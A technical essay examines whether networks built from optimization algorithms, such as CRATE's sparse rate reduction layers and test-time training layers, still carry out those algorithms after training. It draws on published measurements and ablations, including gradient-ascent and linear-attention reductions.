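A layer with a single, easily reached fixed point can still be as hard to interpret as any other. One can turn any ordinary network with layers $h_1,\dots,h_K$ into an equilibrium model by giving the state one block per layer:

$$f(z;x)=\big(h_1(x),\,h_2(z_1),\,\dots,\,h_K(z_{K-1})\big).$$

Bai and colleagues proved in 2019 that repeating one wider layer can reproduce any deep network. The wider layer's state has one block for each of the original network's $K$ layers. After one application the first block matches the output of the original first layer, after two the second block also matches its layer, and after $K$ applications they all do, whatever the starting state. The model therefore has exactly one fixed point, is perfectly path independent and converges in $K$ steps. The last block is the output of the original network, which is no easier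 to understand than before.

Every fixed point minimizes $\tfrac12\|f(z;x)-z\|^2$, so having an objective does not answer the question either. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (Salvatori and Forasassi, 2026) builds networks that compute by lowering a similar quantity, an energy equal to the total squared difference between each unit's state and the value that other units predict for it. This energy is zero exactly at the fixed point of a corresponding equilibrium model. Zero energy shows that the computation has finished, but a wrong Sudoku solution can also have zero energy.

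ISTA's fixed point is a solution to the Lasso, because one can derive the Lasso's optimality conditions from the formula for ISTA's layer. For a trained transformer block, the fixed-point equation specifies where the computation ends, but there is no comparable derivation of what the final state represents.

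## CRATE: a transformer derived from a compression objective

In *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) wrote down an objective for a network's internal states and unrolled an algorithm that optimizes it. The resulting layer looks much like a transformer block, though an ordinary transformer block comes without such an objective. They call the network CRATE and describe it as "fully mathematically interpretable".

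The derivation relies on several approximations. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, found that these approximations can cause a step meant to lower part of the objective to raise it instead.

### Sparse rate reduction

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector, called a token. Let $Z$ be the matrix whose $N$ columns are the tokens, each with $d$ entries. CRATE's layers should maximize the sparse rate reduction,

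$$R(Z)-R^c(Z;U)-\lambda\|Z\|_0 .$$

The coding rate $R$ estimates how much information it takes to store the tokens to within an error $\varepsilon$, treating them as draws from a single Gaussian distribution:

$$R(Z)=\tfrac12\log\det\Big(I+\frac{d}{N\varepsilon^2}Z^\top Z\Big).$$

It grows when the tokens get longer or point in more different directions.

The second term uses $K$ learned subspaces, each with a basis $U_k$ of $p$ orthonormal vectors. It projects the tokens onto each subspace and adds up the coding rates of the projections:

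$$R^c(Z;U)=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^K\log\det\big(I+\gamma\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\big),\qquad \gamma=\frac{p}{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

A large difference $R-R^c$ means the tokens are varied as a whole but take few bits to store when each subspace is encoded separately. The last term counts the nonzero entries of $Z$.

Suppose two tokens of length one lie in the plane, the subspaces are the two axes, and $\varepsilon^2=0.5$. With one token on each axis, $R$ is 1.10 and $R^c$ is 0.69, a difference of 0.41. The difference falls to 0.26 if both tokens lie on the same axis, and to 0.11 if both lie midway between the axes. Rotating the tokens and the subspaces together changes neither rate, but a 45-degree rotation gives the first pair four nonzero entries instead of two, so the sparsity penalty is lower for the unrotated version.

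Each layer learns its own subspaces during training, so the layers may be optimizing different objectives, as in a LISTA network with separate matrices for each layer.

### From the objective to attention

Each layer takes two steps. The first should lower $R^c$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla R^c=\gamma\sum_k U_kU_k^\top Z\,\big(I+\gamma\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\big)^{-1}.$$

Computing one matrix inverse per subspace would be slow, so Yu and colleagues approximate $(I+M)^{-1}$ by $I-M$. This is accurate only when $M$ is small. Where $M$ has an eigenvalue of 0.1, the inverse has an eigenvalue of 0.91 and the approximation has 0.90, but where $M$ has an eigenvalue of 4, the inverse has 0.2 and the approximation has $-3$.

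The approximate gradient contains the matrix $(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$, which holds the inner products between tokens within subspace $k$. Yu and colleagues apply a softmax to it, which turns each column into positive weights that sum to 1 and are largest for the most similar tokens. They want each token to draw only on tokens from its own subspace. The softmax is more of a redesign than an approximation, since it discards the overall size of the inner products.

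They also replace $\sum_kU_kU_k^\top Z$ by $Z$, which is exact if the subspaces are orthogonal to each other and together fill the whole space. A gradient step of size $\kappa$ then becomes

$$(1-\kappa\gamma)\,Z+\kappa\gamma\,\mathrm{MSSA}(Z),$$

$$\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)=\gamma\sum_kU_kU_k^\top Z\,\operatorname{softmax}\big((U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)\big).$$

MSSA is a form of self-attention with one head per subspace. Each head uses a single matrix, $U_k^\top$, in place of the separate query, key and value matrices of a standard attention head.

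CRATE's actual layer differs from this formula in two ways. It computes $Z+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$, without the factor $1-\kappa\gamma$ that would shrink the old tokens. And in the code, a freely trained matrix $W$ replaces the output matrix $\gamma\,[U_1,\dots,U_K]$. The first paper gives simpler implementation as the reason. In a longer version subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?*, Yu and colleagues write that the free matrix also makes training much faster. CRATE-Base correctly classified 70.8% of photographs in the ImageNet-1K dataset with the free matrix and 63.3% with the derived one.

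If $W$ is a free parameter, the attention step need not stay close to a gradient step. The derived step uses the same matrix to project tokens into a subspace and to map them back, but training can make the two maps unrelated. Training can also produce $W=-\gamma\,[U_1,\dots,U_K]$, which reverses the direction of the step.

### The sparsifying step

The second step should lower $\lambda\|Z\|_0-R(Z)$. To avoid another matrix inverse, Yu and colleagues introduce a learned square dictionary $D$ and assume that its columns are nearly orthonormal, so multiplying by $D$ hardly changes $R$. Let $Z'$ be the output of the attention step. If the new tokens $Z$ satisfy $DZ=Z'$, then $R(Z)\approx R(Z')$, and the step only has to minimize the number of nonzero entries in $Z$.

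They then replace that number by the sum of absolute values and the exact constraint by a squared error. This gives a Lasso problem, to which they add the requirement that no entry be negative. The layer takes a single ISTA step on this problem, starting from $Z'$:

$$Z=\max\big(0,\;Z'+\eta D^\top(Z'-DZ')-\eta\lambda\big).$$

One step leaves the tokens far from a solution. With the default settings $\eta=\lambda=0.1$ and an exactly orthonormal $D$, the expression inside the maximum is $0.9\,Z'+0.1\,D^\top Z'-0.01$, so the new tokens are mostly the old ones with their negative entries set to zero. $DZ$ is then generally not close to $Z'$, and the reason for ignoring $R$ no longer applies. Most of the zeros probably come from the ban on negative entries, because the threshold of 0.01 is tiny compared with the typical entry size of 1.

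Yu and colleagues also derive a similar step directly from a bound on $R$ by assuming that the tokens themselves are orthonormal. That version applies $D^\top$ to the whole token instead of adding a small correction. It reached 68.6% accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

### Measurements on trained networks

Since CRATE has a stated objective, one can measure whether its layers improve that objective. Yu and colleagues tested this on CRATE-Small, which has 12 layers and 13.1 million parameters, after training it to classify ImageNet-1K photographs. For 1,000 images, they computed $R^c$ after each attention step and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA step. Both quantities fell from layer to layer in most cases. The share of nonzero entries rose in the last layer, and Yu and colleagues attribute this rise to the linear classifier that follows it.

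Yu and colleagues found the same pattern in three other model sizes, and the deeper networks lowered the two quantities more effectively. An untrained network did not lower them effectively, but the layers improved during training. The researchers conclude that the trained network gradually compresses and sparsifies its tokens, as they designed it to do.

These measurements support the claim less strongly than they seem to. Each layer's $R^c$ uses that layer's own subspaces, so it can fall from one layer to the next because the subspaces changed, even if the tokens did not. In the earlier example, two identical tokens have an $R^c$ of 0.69 when they lie midway between the subspaces and 0.55 when they lie in one of them. Rotating the subspaces by 45 degrees would produce the same drop without changing the tokens.

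Comparing one attention output with the next also doesn't isolate the attention step, because the ISTA step between them may account for the reduction. And the two measured quantities leave out $R$, so a network that shrank every token to zero would score perfectly on both while losing all information about the image.

The longer paper restates the layerwise result and adds a comparison with an ordinary vision transformer (ViT), in which the same two quantities did not fall in this way. The pattern therefore isn't common to all trained transformers, but the comparison is a little unfair because CRATE's layers end by setting negative entries to exactly zero and a ViT's layers don't. As Hu and colleagues point out, the objective is also not properly defined for standard attention, which has no single matrix to supply the subspaces.

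The longer paper also proves a theorem about the compression step. If the tokens lie close to the subspaces and the network has realistic proportions, the negative gradient of $R^c$ points from each token towards its nearest subspace. The theorem concerns the exact gradient, so it does not show that the attention step moves tokens that way.

Three of the CRATE researchers also co-wrote the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*. The preface to its 2026 edition claims more broadly that convolutional networks and transformers in general "can all be mathematically interpreted as (unrolled) optimization algorithms" that compress their data. The measurements on the ordinary ViT are hard to reconcile with this claim, at least if compression is measured by sparse rate reduction.

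### How the attention step can raise the coding rate

Hu and colleagues examined the approximate gradient more closely. The term $R^c$ is a sum of $\tfrac12\log q$ over the eigenvalues $q$ of the matrices $I+\gamma\,(U_k^\top Z)^\top(U_k^\top Z)$, so lowering it means lowering these eigenvalues, which are all at least 1. Approximating the inverse by $I-M$ amounts to expanding the logarithm to second order:

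$$\log q\approx(q-1)-\tfrac12(q-1)^2 .$$

In the derived step, the gradient of the first-order term, $q-1$, shrinks $Z$. The finished layer omits this shrinkage and keeps only the attention part, which comes from $-\tfrac12(q-1)^2$. This term decreases as $q$ moves away from 1, so descending on it makes the eigenvalues grow.

For a single direction in which the tokens have size $s$, setting $\gamma=1$ gives $q=1+s^2$. If $s=0.5$, then $q=1.25$. A step of size 1 using the exact gradient reduces $s$ to $s-s/(1+s^2)=0.1$. Using only the second-order term increases $s$ to $s+s^3=0.625$, which raises $q$ to 1.39 and $\tfrac12\log q$ from 0.11 to 0.16. The table compares the update rules from two starting points.

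| Update rule | Eigenvalue after starting at 1.25 | Eigenvalue after starting at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | 1.01 | 3.56 |
| Both terms of the expansion | 1.02 | 65 |
| Second-order term only | 1.39 | 101 |

Restoring the first-order term fixes the problem only for small eigenvalues. When $q > 2$, the full expansion decreases as $q$ grows, so a descent step on it also increases $q$.

Hu and colleagues tested the attention step alone by running 12 layers of the update $Z+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ without ISTA steps. The tokens were Gaussian noise (196 tokens with 384 entries each), and every layer had six random subspaces. They measured $R^c$ before and after each layer with the same subspaces, so changes in the subspaces could not affect the result. $R^c$ rose in every layer. It also rose with the full second-order expansion, but fell with the exact gradient. These results would be expected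 if the noise had variance 1, because the eigenvalues that differ from 1 would then average about 197, far outside the range where the expansion is accurate.

However, the rise may come mostly from an increase in the tokens' norms. With noise of variance 1, a token's inner product with itself within one subspace is about 64, while its inner products with other tokens are typically around 8 in absolute value. The softmax then puts nearly all its weight on the token itself, and $Z+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$ roughly doubles every token. Doubling the tokens raises $R^c$ even though their directions stay the same.

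Real CRATE networks apply layer normalization before each step, which resets every token to a standard size (up to learned factors). This largely cancels the effect of the missing shrinkage. The derived step with $\kappa\gamma=0.5$ is exactly half of $Z+\mathrm{MSSA}(Z)$, and normalization removes the factor of two. For example, with two tokens of length one in a single subspace, inner product 0.5 and $\gamma=1$, the attention step raises $R^c$ from 0.66 to 1.26. But the step also makes the tokens more alike, and when they are rescaled to length one, $R^c$ is 0.61. So whether the step counts as expansion or compression can depend on whether $R^c$ is measured before or after normalization.

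### Full networks on CIFAR

Hu and colleagues also measured complete networks with both steps. They trained 12-layer models on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, and tracked the whole objective with its sign reversed,

$$\lambda\|Z\|_0+R^c(Z;U)-R(Z),\qquad\lambda=0.1,$$

so that lower is better. In untrained networks, this measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. As training went on, it increased at every layer of every model, except in the last few layers of one variant.

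They see the fall at initialization as partial support for the design, and suggest that the ISTA step does some of the compressing by removing negative entries. But an untrained network has random subspaces and dictionaries, so this fall comes from the architecture, not from training. They explain the later rise as training counteracting too much compression, which discards information needed for classification.

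| | ImageNet test | Attention-only test | CIFAR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | $R^c$ and share of nonzero entries, separately | $R^c$ | Whole objective, sign reversed |
| Subspaces | Each layer's own | The same before and after a step | Each layer's own |
| Network | CRATE, mainly trained | Random attention steps | CRATE and variants, before and during training |
| Across layers | Falls in most cases | Rises | Untrained: falls for about nine layers, then rises |
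| Effect of training | Layers lower both quantities more effectively | None, since no training took place | Raises the measure at almost every layer |

The two accounts disagree most about training, but both could be right. Yu and colleagues describe how effectively the quantities fall across the layers, while Hu and colleagues describe how high the measure is at each layer. Training could raise the measure at every layer and still make it fall more steeply from layer to layer. Training could also lower $R$ by more than it lowers the other two terms, which would raise the sign-reversed measure and wouldn't show up in the ImageNet test. Measuring all three terms on the same trained networks, before and after each step, would settle much of the disagreement.

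The sparsity term also dominates the CIFAR measure, at least as the formula is written. For 196 tokens whose entries have variance 1, $R$ is about 4 per token and $R^c$ is about 5, while the sparsity term contributes 19 if half the entries are nonzero. Most of the rise during training could therefore come from tokens gaining nonzero entries, with little change in compression.

On whether a trained CRATE still runs its algorithm, the attention-only test provides the cleanest evidence about a single step, but it used noise and no normalization. The CIFAR test is closer to real use and provides no evidence that training brings the network closer to its objective. Neither test shows that the trained network has stopped compressing.

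### Reversing and transposing the output matrix

If the attention step has the wrong sign, reversing the sign should help. Hu and colleagues trained several versions of CRATE that differ only in the output matrix of the attention step. The versions with a derived, transposed or fixed matrix have 3.94 million parameters, and the version with a free matrix has 5.71 million.

| Output matrix | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
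|---|---|---|
| Derived from the objective | 76.87% | 43.40% |
| Derived, with the sign reversed | 81.52% | 55.11% |
| Fixed random matrix | 80.73% | not reported |
| Identity matrix | 83.18% | not reported |
| Derived, then transposed | 85.49% | 60.59% |
| Free, as in CRATE | 86.67% | 62.40% |

Reversing the sign improved accuracy, by almost 12 percentage points on CIFAR-100. In the longer CRATE paper, the decoder includes a step with this sign, intended to undo the compression.

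The sign matters here even though the models were trained from scratch, whereas it did not matter in the test-time training layers of Liu and colleagues. This is probably because the derived output matrix is tied to the other weights. Training cannot undo the reversal by changing $U_k$ to $-U_k$, because that leaves $U_kU_k^\top$ the same. In the version of CRATE that people use, the output matrix is free and could absorb a change of sign, so the argument about ascent does not directly apply to it.

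The other rows make it doubtful that the reversed version does better because it follows the objective more faithfully. The identity matrix and the transposed matrix are not derived from sparse rate reduction, yet both did better than the reversed version. Even a fixed random matrix beat the derived one. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their more faithful version performs worse than the transposed one.

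### The objective as a predictor and a regularizer

The objective may be useful even if the layers don't optimize it. Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10, varying the batch size, learning rate, width, dropout and output matrix, and stopped each at the same training loss. They compared the sign-reversed objective, averaged over layers, with the generalization gap (validation loss minus training loss).

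Networks with a lower measure tended to have a smaller gap. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.445 for the narrower networks and 0.407 for the wider ones. If there are no ties, 0.445 means the two rankings agree on about 72% of pairs of networks. None of the 22 other measures tested had a higher overall correlation at either width, although the best of them came close for the narrower networks, at 0.415. The correlation varied a lot depending on which setting was changed. In the narrower networks, it was 0.714 across output matrices but slightly negative across batch sizes.

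They also added the measure to the training loss as a penalty on the last layer. Accuracy rose for all four versions they tested, by 1.13 percentage points for the derived matrix on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.12 for CRATE on either dataset. A gain of 0.12 points could be chance. Penalizing a randomly chosen layer at each step made all four versions worse on CIFAR-10, with CRATE falling from 86.67% to 85.36%. If each layer were supposed to improve the objective, one would expect this penalty to help.

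### Interpretability without descent

Yu and colleagues also offer evidence of interpretability that does not depend on descent. When they trained CRATE only to classify images, its attention maps often traced the outlines of objects, while those of a ViT trained the same way did not. To find the cause, they swapped each half of the layer between CRATE and a ViT. They scored segmentation by the overlap between predicted and true object regions.

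| Attention | Second half of the layer | Segmentation score | ImageNet-1K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRATE | ISTA step | 23.9 | 74.2% |
| CRATE | Ordinary network | 22.0 | 79.2% |
| Standard | ISTA step | 18.4 | 77.8% |
| Standard | Ordinary network (ViT) | 14.1 | 80.9% |

Replacing only a ViT's attention with CRATE's produces most of the improvement in its attention maps, but lowers accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The main difference is that CRATE's attention uses one matrix for queries, keys and values. Training cannot undo this sharing, so the clearer attention maps may come from this restriction on the weights, whether or not the layers lower the objective that motivated it.

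## Test-time training layers: when gradient ascent works as well as descent

CRATE's derivation relies on approximations, so its attention step may raise the quantity it should lower. In test-time training (TTT) layers, the step itself is not in doubt, because their code computes the gradient of an explicit loss and follows it whenever the network reads new input. Training cannot change that code, but it does determine the data those steps work on, and the network may use the result for something other than what the loss describes.

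### A layer that learns while it reads

*Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test-time training (TTT) layer as a replacement for attention in language models. Attention stores every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. A TTT layer instead summarizes the earlier tokens in the fixed-size set of weights $W$ of a small inner network $f$.

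From each token $x_t$ the layer computes a key, a value and a query with three learned matrices:

$$k_t=\theta_Kx_t,\qquad v_t=\theta_Vx_t,\qquad q_t=\theta_Qx_t .$$

It takes a gradient step that should teach the inner network to map the key to the value, then passes the query through the updated network:

$$W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\,\nabla_W\tfrac12\|f(k_t;W_{t-1})-v_t\|^2,\qquad z_t=f(q_t;W_t).$$

To save time, Sun and colleagues compute the gradients for 16 tokens at once, all from the same weights.

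This inner loop restarts with each text. The outer loop, which is ordinary training, sets the three matrices, the starting weights and the step size so that the whole network predicts the next token well. The outer loss does not include the inner loss.

Suppose the inner network multiplies its input by a row of two numbers, $W$, which starts at $(0,0)$, and the step size is 1. Storing the value 3 under the key $(1,0)$ and the value 5 under $(0,1)$ gives $W=(3,5)$, so the query $(1,0)$ returns 3. If the value for $(1,0)$ later changes to 4, another gradient step gives $W=(4,5)$, because it subtracts the old prediction as it adds the new value.

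The example follows the usual account of these layers, in which the inner loop stores associations and the query retrieves them. Sun and colleagues describe the process as compressing the text into the weights. In a 125-million-parameter network, they found that one step lowered the inner loss on the current token, and that the advantage over the starting weights grew as the network read more text. Later designers added deeper inner networks and more elaborate inner optimizers to make the storage more accurate. *TTT in VLA Models* (2026), a paper on robot control, still describes the inner weights as carrying memory.

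### Four tests of the memory account

Liu and colleagues tested this account on two published designs, LaCT and ViTTT. LaCT updates its inner network one large chunk of tokens at a time, and they tested it on language modeling and on drawing a scene from a new viewpoint. They tested ViTTT on classifying ImageNet photographs.

| Version | Language, perplexity | New viewpoints, PSNR | ImageNet accuracy |
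|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 dB | 79.34% |
| Gradient ascent in the inner loop | 16.19 | 25.85 dB | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 dB | 79.18% |

For the gradient ascent results, the researchers reversed the sign of the inner gradient and trained each model from scratch. Every inner step then raised the inner loss, but the models performed about as well as those using gradient descent. Since the same reversal ruins a model that has already been trained, this result shows only that a network can learn to work with either ascent or descent.

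Liu and colleagues do not say whether they retrained the models that use keys as queries. If they did, the result would mean only that a model can manage without separate queries, whereas if they did not, it would mean that a trained model hardly uses the difference between keys and queries. Either way, the result would not rule out retrieval, since a token's key can match earlier tokens' keys just as a query can.

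The other two tests used trained models. In the model for new viewpoints, each layer's keys and queries fell in clearly different regions of a two-dimensional t-SNE plot. The inner network therefore learns from keys and then receives queries unlike them, which should make retrieval unreliable. But t-SNE distorts distances, so we can't use the plot to measure how much the mismatch reduces accuracy.

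In the remaining test, extra inner steps lowered the inner loss but worsened the output. Liu and colleagues themselves attribute the decline to a mismatch, since the rest of the network had learned to use the result of the original number of steps. The output could therefore get worse even if the memory had improved.

The decline is even less surprising given LaCT's loss, the negative inner product $-v^\top f(k)$, which has no minimum because a larger output in the direction of $v$ always lowers it. In a linear inner network, a second step on the same pair writes it again at the same strength, which lowers the loss without making the stored value more accurate. Extra steps can help with a different loss. *GradMem* (2026) writes a text into a few memory tokens by gradient descent on the error in reconstructing that text, and more steps improve its retrieval of stored pairs.

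### Rewriting the update as linear attention

Liu and colleagues offer another description of what the layer computes. Their theorem assumes that the inner network ends in a linear layer without a bias, so that

$$f(x)=W\varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi$ stands for all the earlier layers. Let $\mathcal L$ be the inner loss. By the chain rule, a gradient step changes the last layer by the product of a column and a row:

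$$W_{\text{new}}=W+g\,\varphi(k)^\top,\qquad g=-\eta\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial f(k)} .$$

The step may also change the earlier layers, from $\varphi$ to $\varphi_{\text{new}}$. Passing the query through the updated network gives

$$W_{\text{new}}\,\varphi_{\text{new}}(q)=W\varphi_{\text{new}}(q)+\big(\varphi(k)^\top\varphi_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,g .$$

The number in the large brackets measures how similar the transformed key and query are, and it multiplies the vector $g$. Repeating this for every token, with $\varphi_i$ for the earlier layers just before token $i$'s update, gives

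$$z_t=W_0\,\varphi_{t+1}(q_t)+\sum_{i\le t}\big(\varphi_i(k_i)^\top\varphi_{t+1}(q_t)\big)\,g_i .$$

Linear attention, which is attention without the softmax, outputs $\sum_i(k_i^\top q_t)\,v_i$. The layer therefore has the same form, with transformed keys and queries and $g_i$ in place of the value $v_i$. Momentum in the inner optimizer only changes the weight on each $g_i$.

Sun and colleagues had already proved an exact equivalence in a special case: a linear inner network that starts at zero, with all gradients taken at the starting weights. The new theorem covers much more, but it also uses "linear attention" more loosely. In the ordinary version, the transformation of the keys is fixed and each value depends only on its own token. Here $\varphi_i$ can change as the network reads. With squared error,

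$$g_i=\eta\,\big(v_i-W_i\varphi_i(k_i)\big),$$

so the effective value also depends on everything already in $W_i$. The memory in the earlier example, which replaced 3 by 4, has this form too. Fitting the theorem's formula is therefore compatible with storing associations and correcting them.

### Where the minus sign goes

For the inner-product loss, $g=\eta v$ under descent and $g=-\eta v$ under ascent. Training can undo this sign change by replacing $\theta_V$ with $-\theta_V$. Since the loss is proportional to $v$, negating $v$ reverses every inner gradient, including those for the earlier layers. An ascent model with negated values therefore computes exactly what the original descent model did.

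This only works if the rest of the network doesn't use the same values. In a reply to Liu and colleagues, Hu proves a version that leaves the values unchanged. It negates the starting weights of the inner network's last layer and the matrix applied to that layer's output. For example, if an inner weight starts at 1 and descent would add 0.5 to it, ascent moves it to 0.5. Descent from $-1$ moves it to $-0.5$, and the negated matrix turns this into 0.5.

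LaCT and ViTTT both use inner-product losses, so ascent and descent should perform equally well after retraining whether or not the layer acts as a memory. Hu also inspected ViTTT's code and found that the ascent option switches only one of the inner network's two parts to ascent. The convolution part still uses descent, so the 79.61% comes from a model that uses both.

Squared error has no such symmetry. In a linear memory with keys of length one, descent multiplies the error on the current pair by $1-\eta$ and ascent multiplies it by $1+\eta$, and negating the value doesn't undo that. Hu trained a small classifier with squared error both ways. It saw 12 labelled examples and had to assign a new example to one of eight classes. Averaged over three runs, it was right 79.5% of the time with descent and 70.4% with ascent, so the direction mattered, though the classifier still learned something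 useful with ascent.

LaCT and ViTTT thus carry out the algorithm's operations without needing to minimize its objective. Each inner step uses the exact gradient, but the outer loop trains the model to predict well, regardless of the inner loss. Under ascent, the inner network moves away from the values it was supposed to reproduce, and training adapts the surrounding weights to use the result. The direction of the inner loss therefore doesn't show whether the layer is doing its job. The ascent test shows that the layer doesn't need to reproduce its nominal values. It can still carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, as linear attention does.

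### Reducing the layer to linear attention

If the inner loop is only a form of attention, many of its components may be unnecessary. Liu and colleagues removed these components one by one, without restoring any.

| Version | Language, perplexity | New viewpoints, PSNR | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.43 | 25.94 dB | 79.34% |
| Update only the last inner layer | 15.93 | 25.97 dB | 79.63% |
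| No weight normalization | 16.31 | 25.93 dB | 79.63% |
| One linear layer as the inner network | 16.23 | 25.71 dB | 79.39% |
| No separate step size per token | 16.12 | 25.70 dB | 79.39% |
| No momentum | 15.97 | 25.70 dB | 79.39% |
| No gradient orthogonalization (ViTTT: normalization) | 16.80 | 25.73 dB | 79.54% |

The last version is ordinary linear attention. Compared with the original models, its perplexity is 0.37 higher (worse), its image quality is 0.21 dB lower, and its classification score is 0.2 points higher. Compared with the best version, its perplexity is 0.87 higher, its image quality is 0.24 dB lower, and its classification score is 0.09 points lower. In the language model, this version of the layer processes tokens 29 times as fast as the original, partly because it can handle them in parallel.

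Updating only the last inner layer gave the best result on all three tasks. This resembles an older finding about MAML, a method for learning new tasks from a few examples. MAML's outer loop learns starting weights for a network, and its inner loop adapts them to each task with a few gradient steps. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) tested whether the inner loop learns new features by letting it change only the last layer after training. Accuracy fell only from 63.1% to 61.0% with five examples per class, and from 46.9% to 46.3% with one.

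Models trained with inner updates to the last layer alone also did about as well as MAML. The last layer has to change in these tasks, because each task assigns the output units to different classes. Nearly everything else came from the outer loop, although MAML's inner loop could change the whole network. The finding may not hold for unfamiliar data. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a later method designed to make the inner loop change the features, did better than both MAML and the last-layer version when the test tasks came from a different dataset.

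Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions about language models in *Modular TTT*, using their own code. Their 160-million-parameter model had a validation loss of 3.0380 with squared error and 3.0383 with the inner product. A linear inner network did better than any of the deeper ones they tried, though adding a simple nonlinearity after its one layer helped a little.

They suggest that depth makes a single gradient step unreliable. In an inner network that multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$, the weights $(1,1)$ and $(2,\,0.5)$ compute the same function. But a small gradient step changes the product $w_1w_2$ in proportion to $w_1^2+w_2^2$, which is 2 for the first pair and 4.25 for the second. The outer loop must therefore find both a good function and a good way to split it between the layers.

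### Where plain linear attention falls short

The theorem covers layers that learn to map keys to values, but not designs whose inner loop trains on the final task, such as predicting the next token. Liu and colleagues expect their results to extend to other key-value designs, including Titans, but they tested only LaCT and ViTTT. *Online Neural Space Time Memory for Dynamic Novel View Synthesis* (2026) points out that Liu and colleagues' scenes were static and needed only one chunk update. The 2026 paper's model makes up to 60 successive updates as a scene moves, so it depends more on keeping the memory stable.

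Sun and colleagues' original layers also fit the theorem poorly, because they normalize the inner network's output. One can still apply the theorem to the linear part before the normalization, but plain linear attention performed much worse in their experiments. It had a perplexity of 15.23, which they lowered to 11.99 by adding components and then to 11.09 by changing the surrounding architecture. The largest drop, 1.70, came from computing gradients for 16 tokens at a time instead of all 2,048 at once. The only difference is that later gradients are computed using weights that earlier steps have already updated. This would change nothing in a linear memory with an inner-product loss, where the gradient doesn't depend on the current weights.

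The inner network matters more when the surrounding weights cannot adapt to it. In *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced the attention in an already trained image classifier and trained only the new parameters. The original classifier scored 72.05%, a two-layer TTT network 65.98% and linear attention 3.71%. The comparison is a little unfair to plain linear attention, which adds no parameters to train, but even with extra trainable projections of about the same size as the TTT network, linear attention reached only 24.39%. When Li and colleagues trained all the weights, the gap shrank, with the two-layer network scoring 68.14% and plain linear attention 63.30%. Much of the inner network's apparent redundancy therefore depends on retraining the weights around it.

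### The same equation read the other way

Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, use the link to linear attention to argue for the opposite view. Ordinary linear attention updates its state by

$$M_t=M_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top .$$

The linear attention update is one gradient descent step of size 1 on $-v_t^\top Mk_t$. A TTT layer that is equivalent to linear attention can therefore still be described as a memory trained by gradient descent, and so can linear attention itself. Behrouz and colleagues extend this reading to a whole model and its training. They treat momentum as a memory of past gradients, and MAML as a pair of learning problems in which one supplies the starting point for the other.

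Their definition of memory is broad enough to include any change that an input causes in a network. By that definition, a layer trained with gradient ascent also has a memory, so Liu and colleagues' tests can't show that the layer lacks one. The dispute is partly about what "memory" means. Both papers agree on the equation, and Liu and colleagues dispute the narrower claim that accurate storage makes the layer work.

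The two views lead to different designs. Behrouz and colleagues recommend more expressive inner optimizers, whereas the reductions above suggest simpler ones are often enough. For example, removing momentum improved LaCT's perplexity from 16.12 to 15.97.

### What finished models use the inner loop for

Hu measured how much two trained models depend on their inner updates, without retraining either model after making changes. Both models use the test-time training layers of Sun and colleagues, and Hu tested them on about 100,000 tokens of *War and Peace*.

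| Inner update | Perplexity, 760 million parameters | Perplexity, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 12.77 | 11.34 |
| Without the part that subtracts the prediction | 13.15 | 11.68 |
| None | 54.18 | 50.56 |
| Sign reversed | 2,596 | 1,530 |

Both models rely heavily on what the inner loop writes, but only slightly on the explicit correction of earlier predictions. The normalization helps to explain this. The layer compares a normalized prediction $\hat z$ with a target $u$, and

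$$\tfrac12\|\hat z-u\|^2=\tfrac12\|\hat z\|^2-\hat z^\top u+\tfrac12\|u\|^2 .$$

At the start of training, normalization fixes the length of $\hat z$, so only the middle term can change. The squared error then acts like an inner-product loss, and the correction almost vanishes. Training rescales each entry separately, which restores some of the correction. In the trained models, the part of the gradient that comes from the prediction was about a quarter as large as the whole gradient. The rest still depends on the current weights through the normalization, so removing the prediction part doesn't remove every way of revising a stored value. Hu did not test whether the models replace an outdated fact when the text contradicts it.

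Whether the stored content can be recalled depends on the outer loss. *Mem-TTT* (2026) adds such a memory to models that control robots and tests whether it can be used to pick out a past moment from 512 candidates. An untrained memory succeeded 7.2% of the time. Training it to help predict the robot's actions reduced this to 5.2%, while training it to recall past moments raised it to 16.8%. Setting the inner step size to zero raised the error in recalling past content from 0.079 to 1.173, so the recalled content came from the inner updates.

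## What an architecture can guarantee after training

Training cannot remove the gradient step from a test-time training layer, because the step is part of the code, but it can change what the step achieves. This weakens the usual case for trusting networks built from algorithms, which runs as follows:

1. Each layer comes from a step of an algorithm that people understand.
2. Training changes the numbers in a layer but keeps its form.
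3. Therefore people can understand, and trust, the trained network as that algorithm.

Shlezinger and colleagues make this case, writing that unfolding combines "the interpretability and domain-specific rigor of classical solvers" with the flexibility of learning. The first premise already fails for CRATE's attention step, whose derivation relies on approximations that can reverse the step's effect. The second premise is true but weak, because a layer's form preserves only the properties that hold for every setting of its free parameters, and the set of such properties shrinks quickly as training gets more freedom.

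| What training may change in an ISTA layer | True for every setting | False for some settings |
|---|---|---|
| A positive step size, with the threshold equal to $\lambda$ times the step | Lasso solutions are fixed points | The objective never rises |
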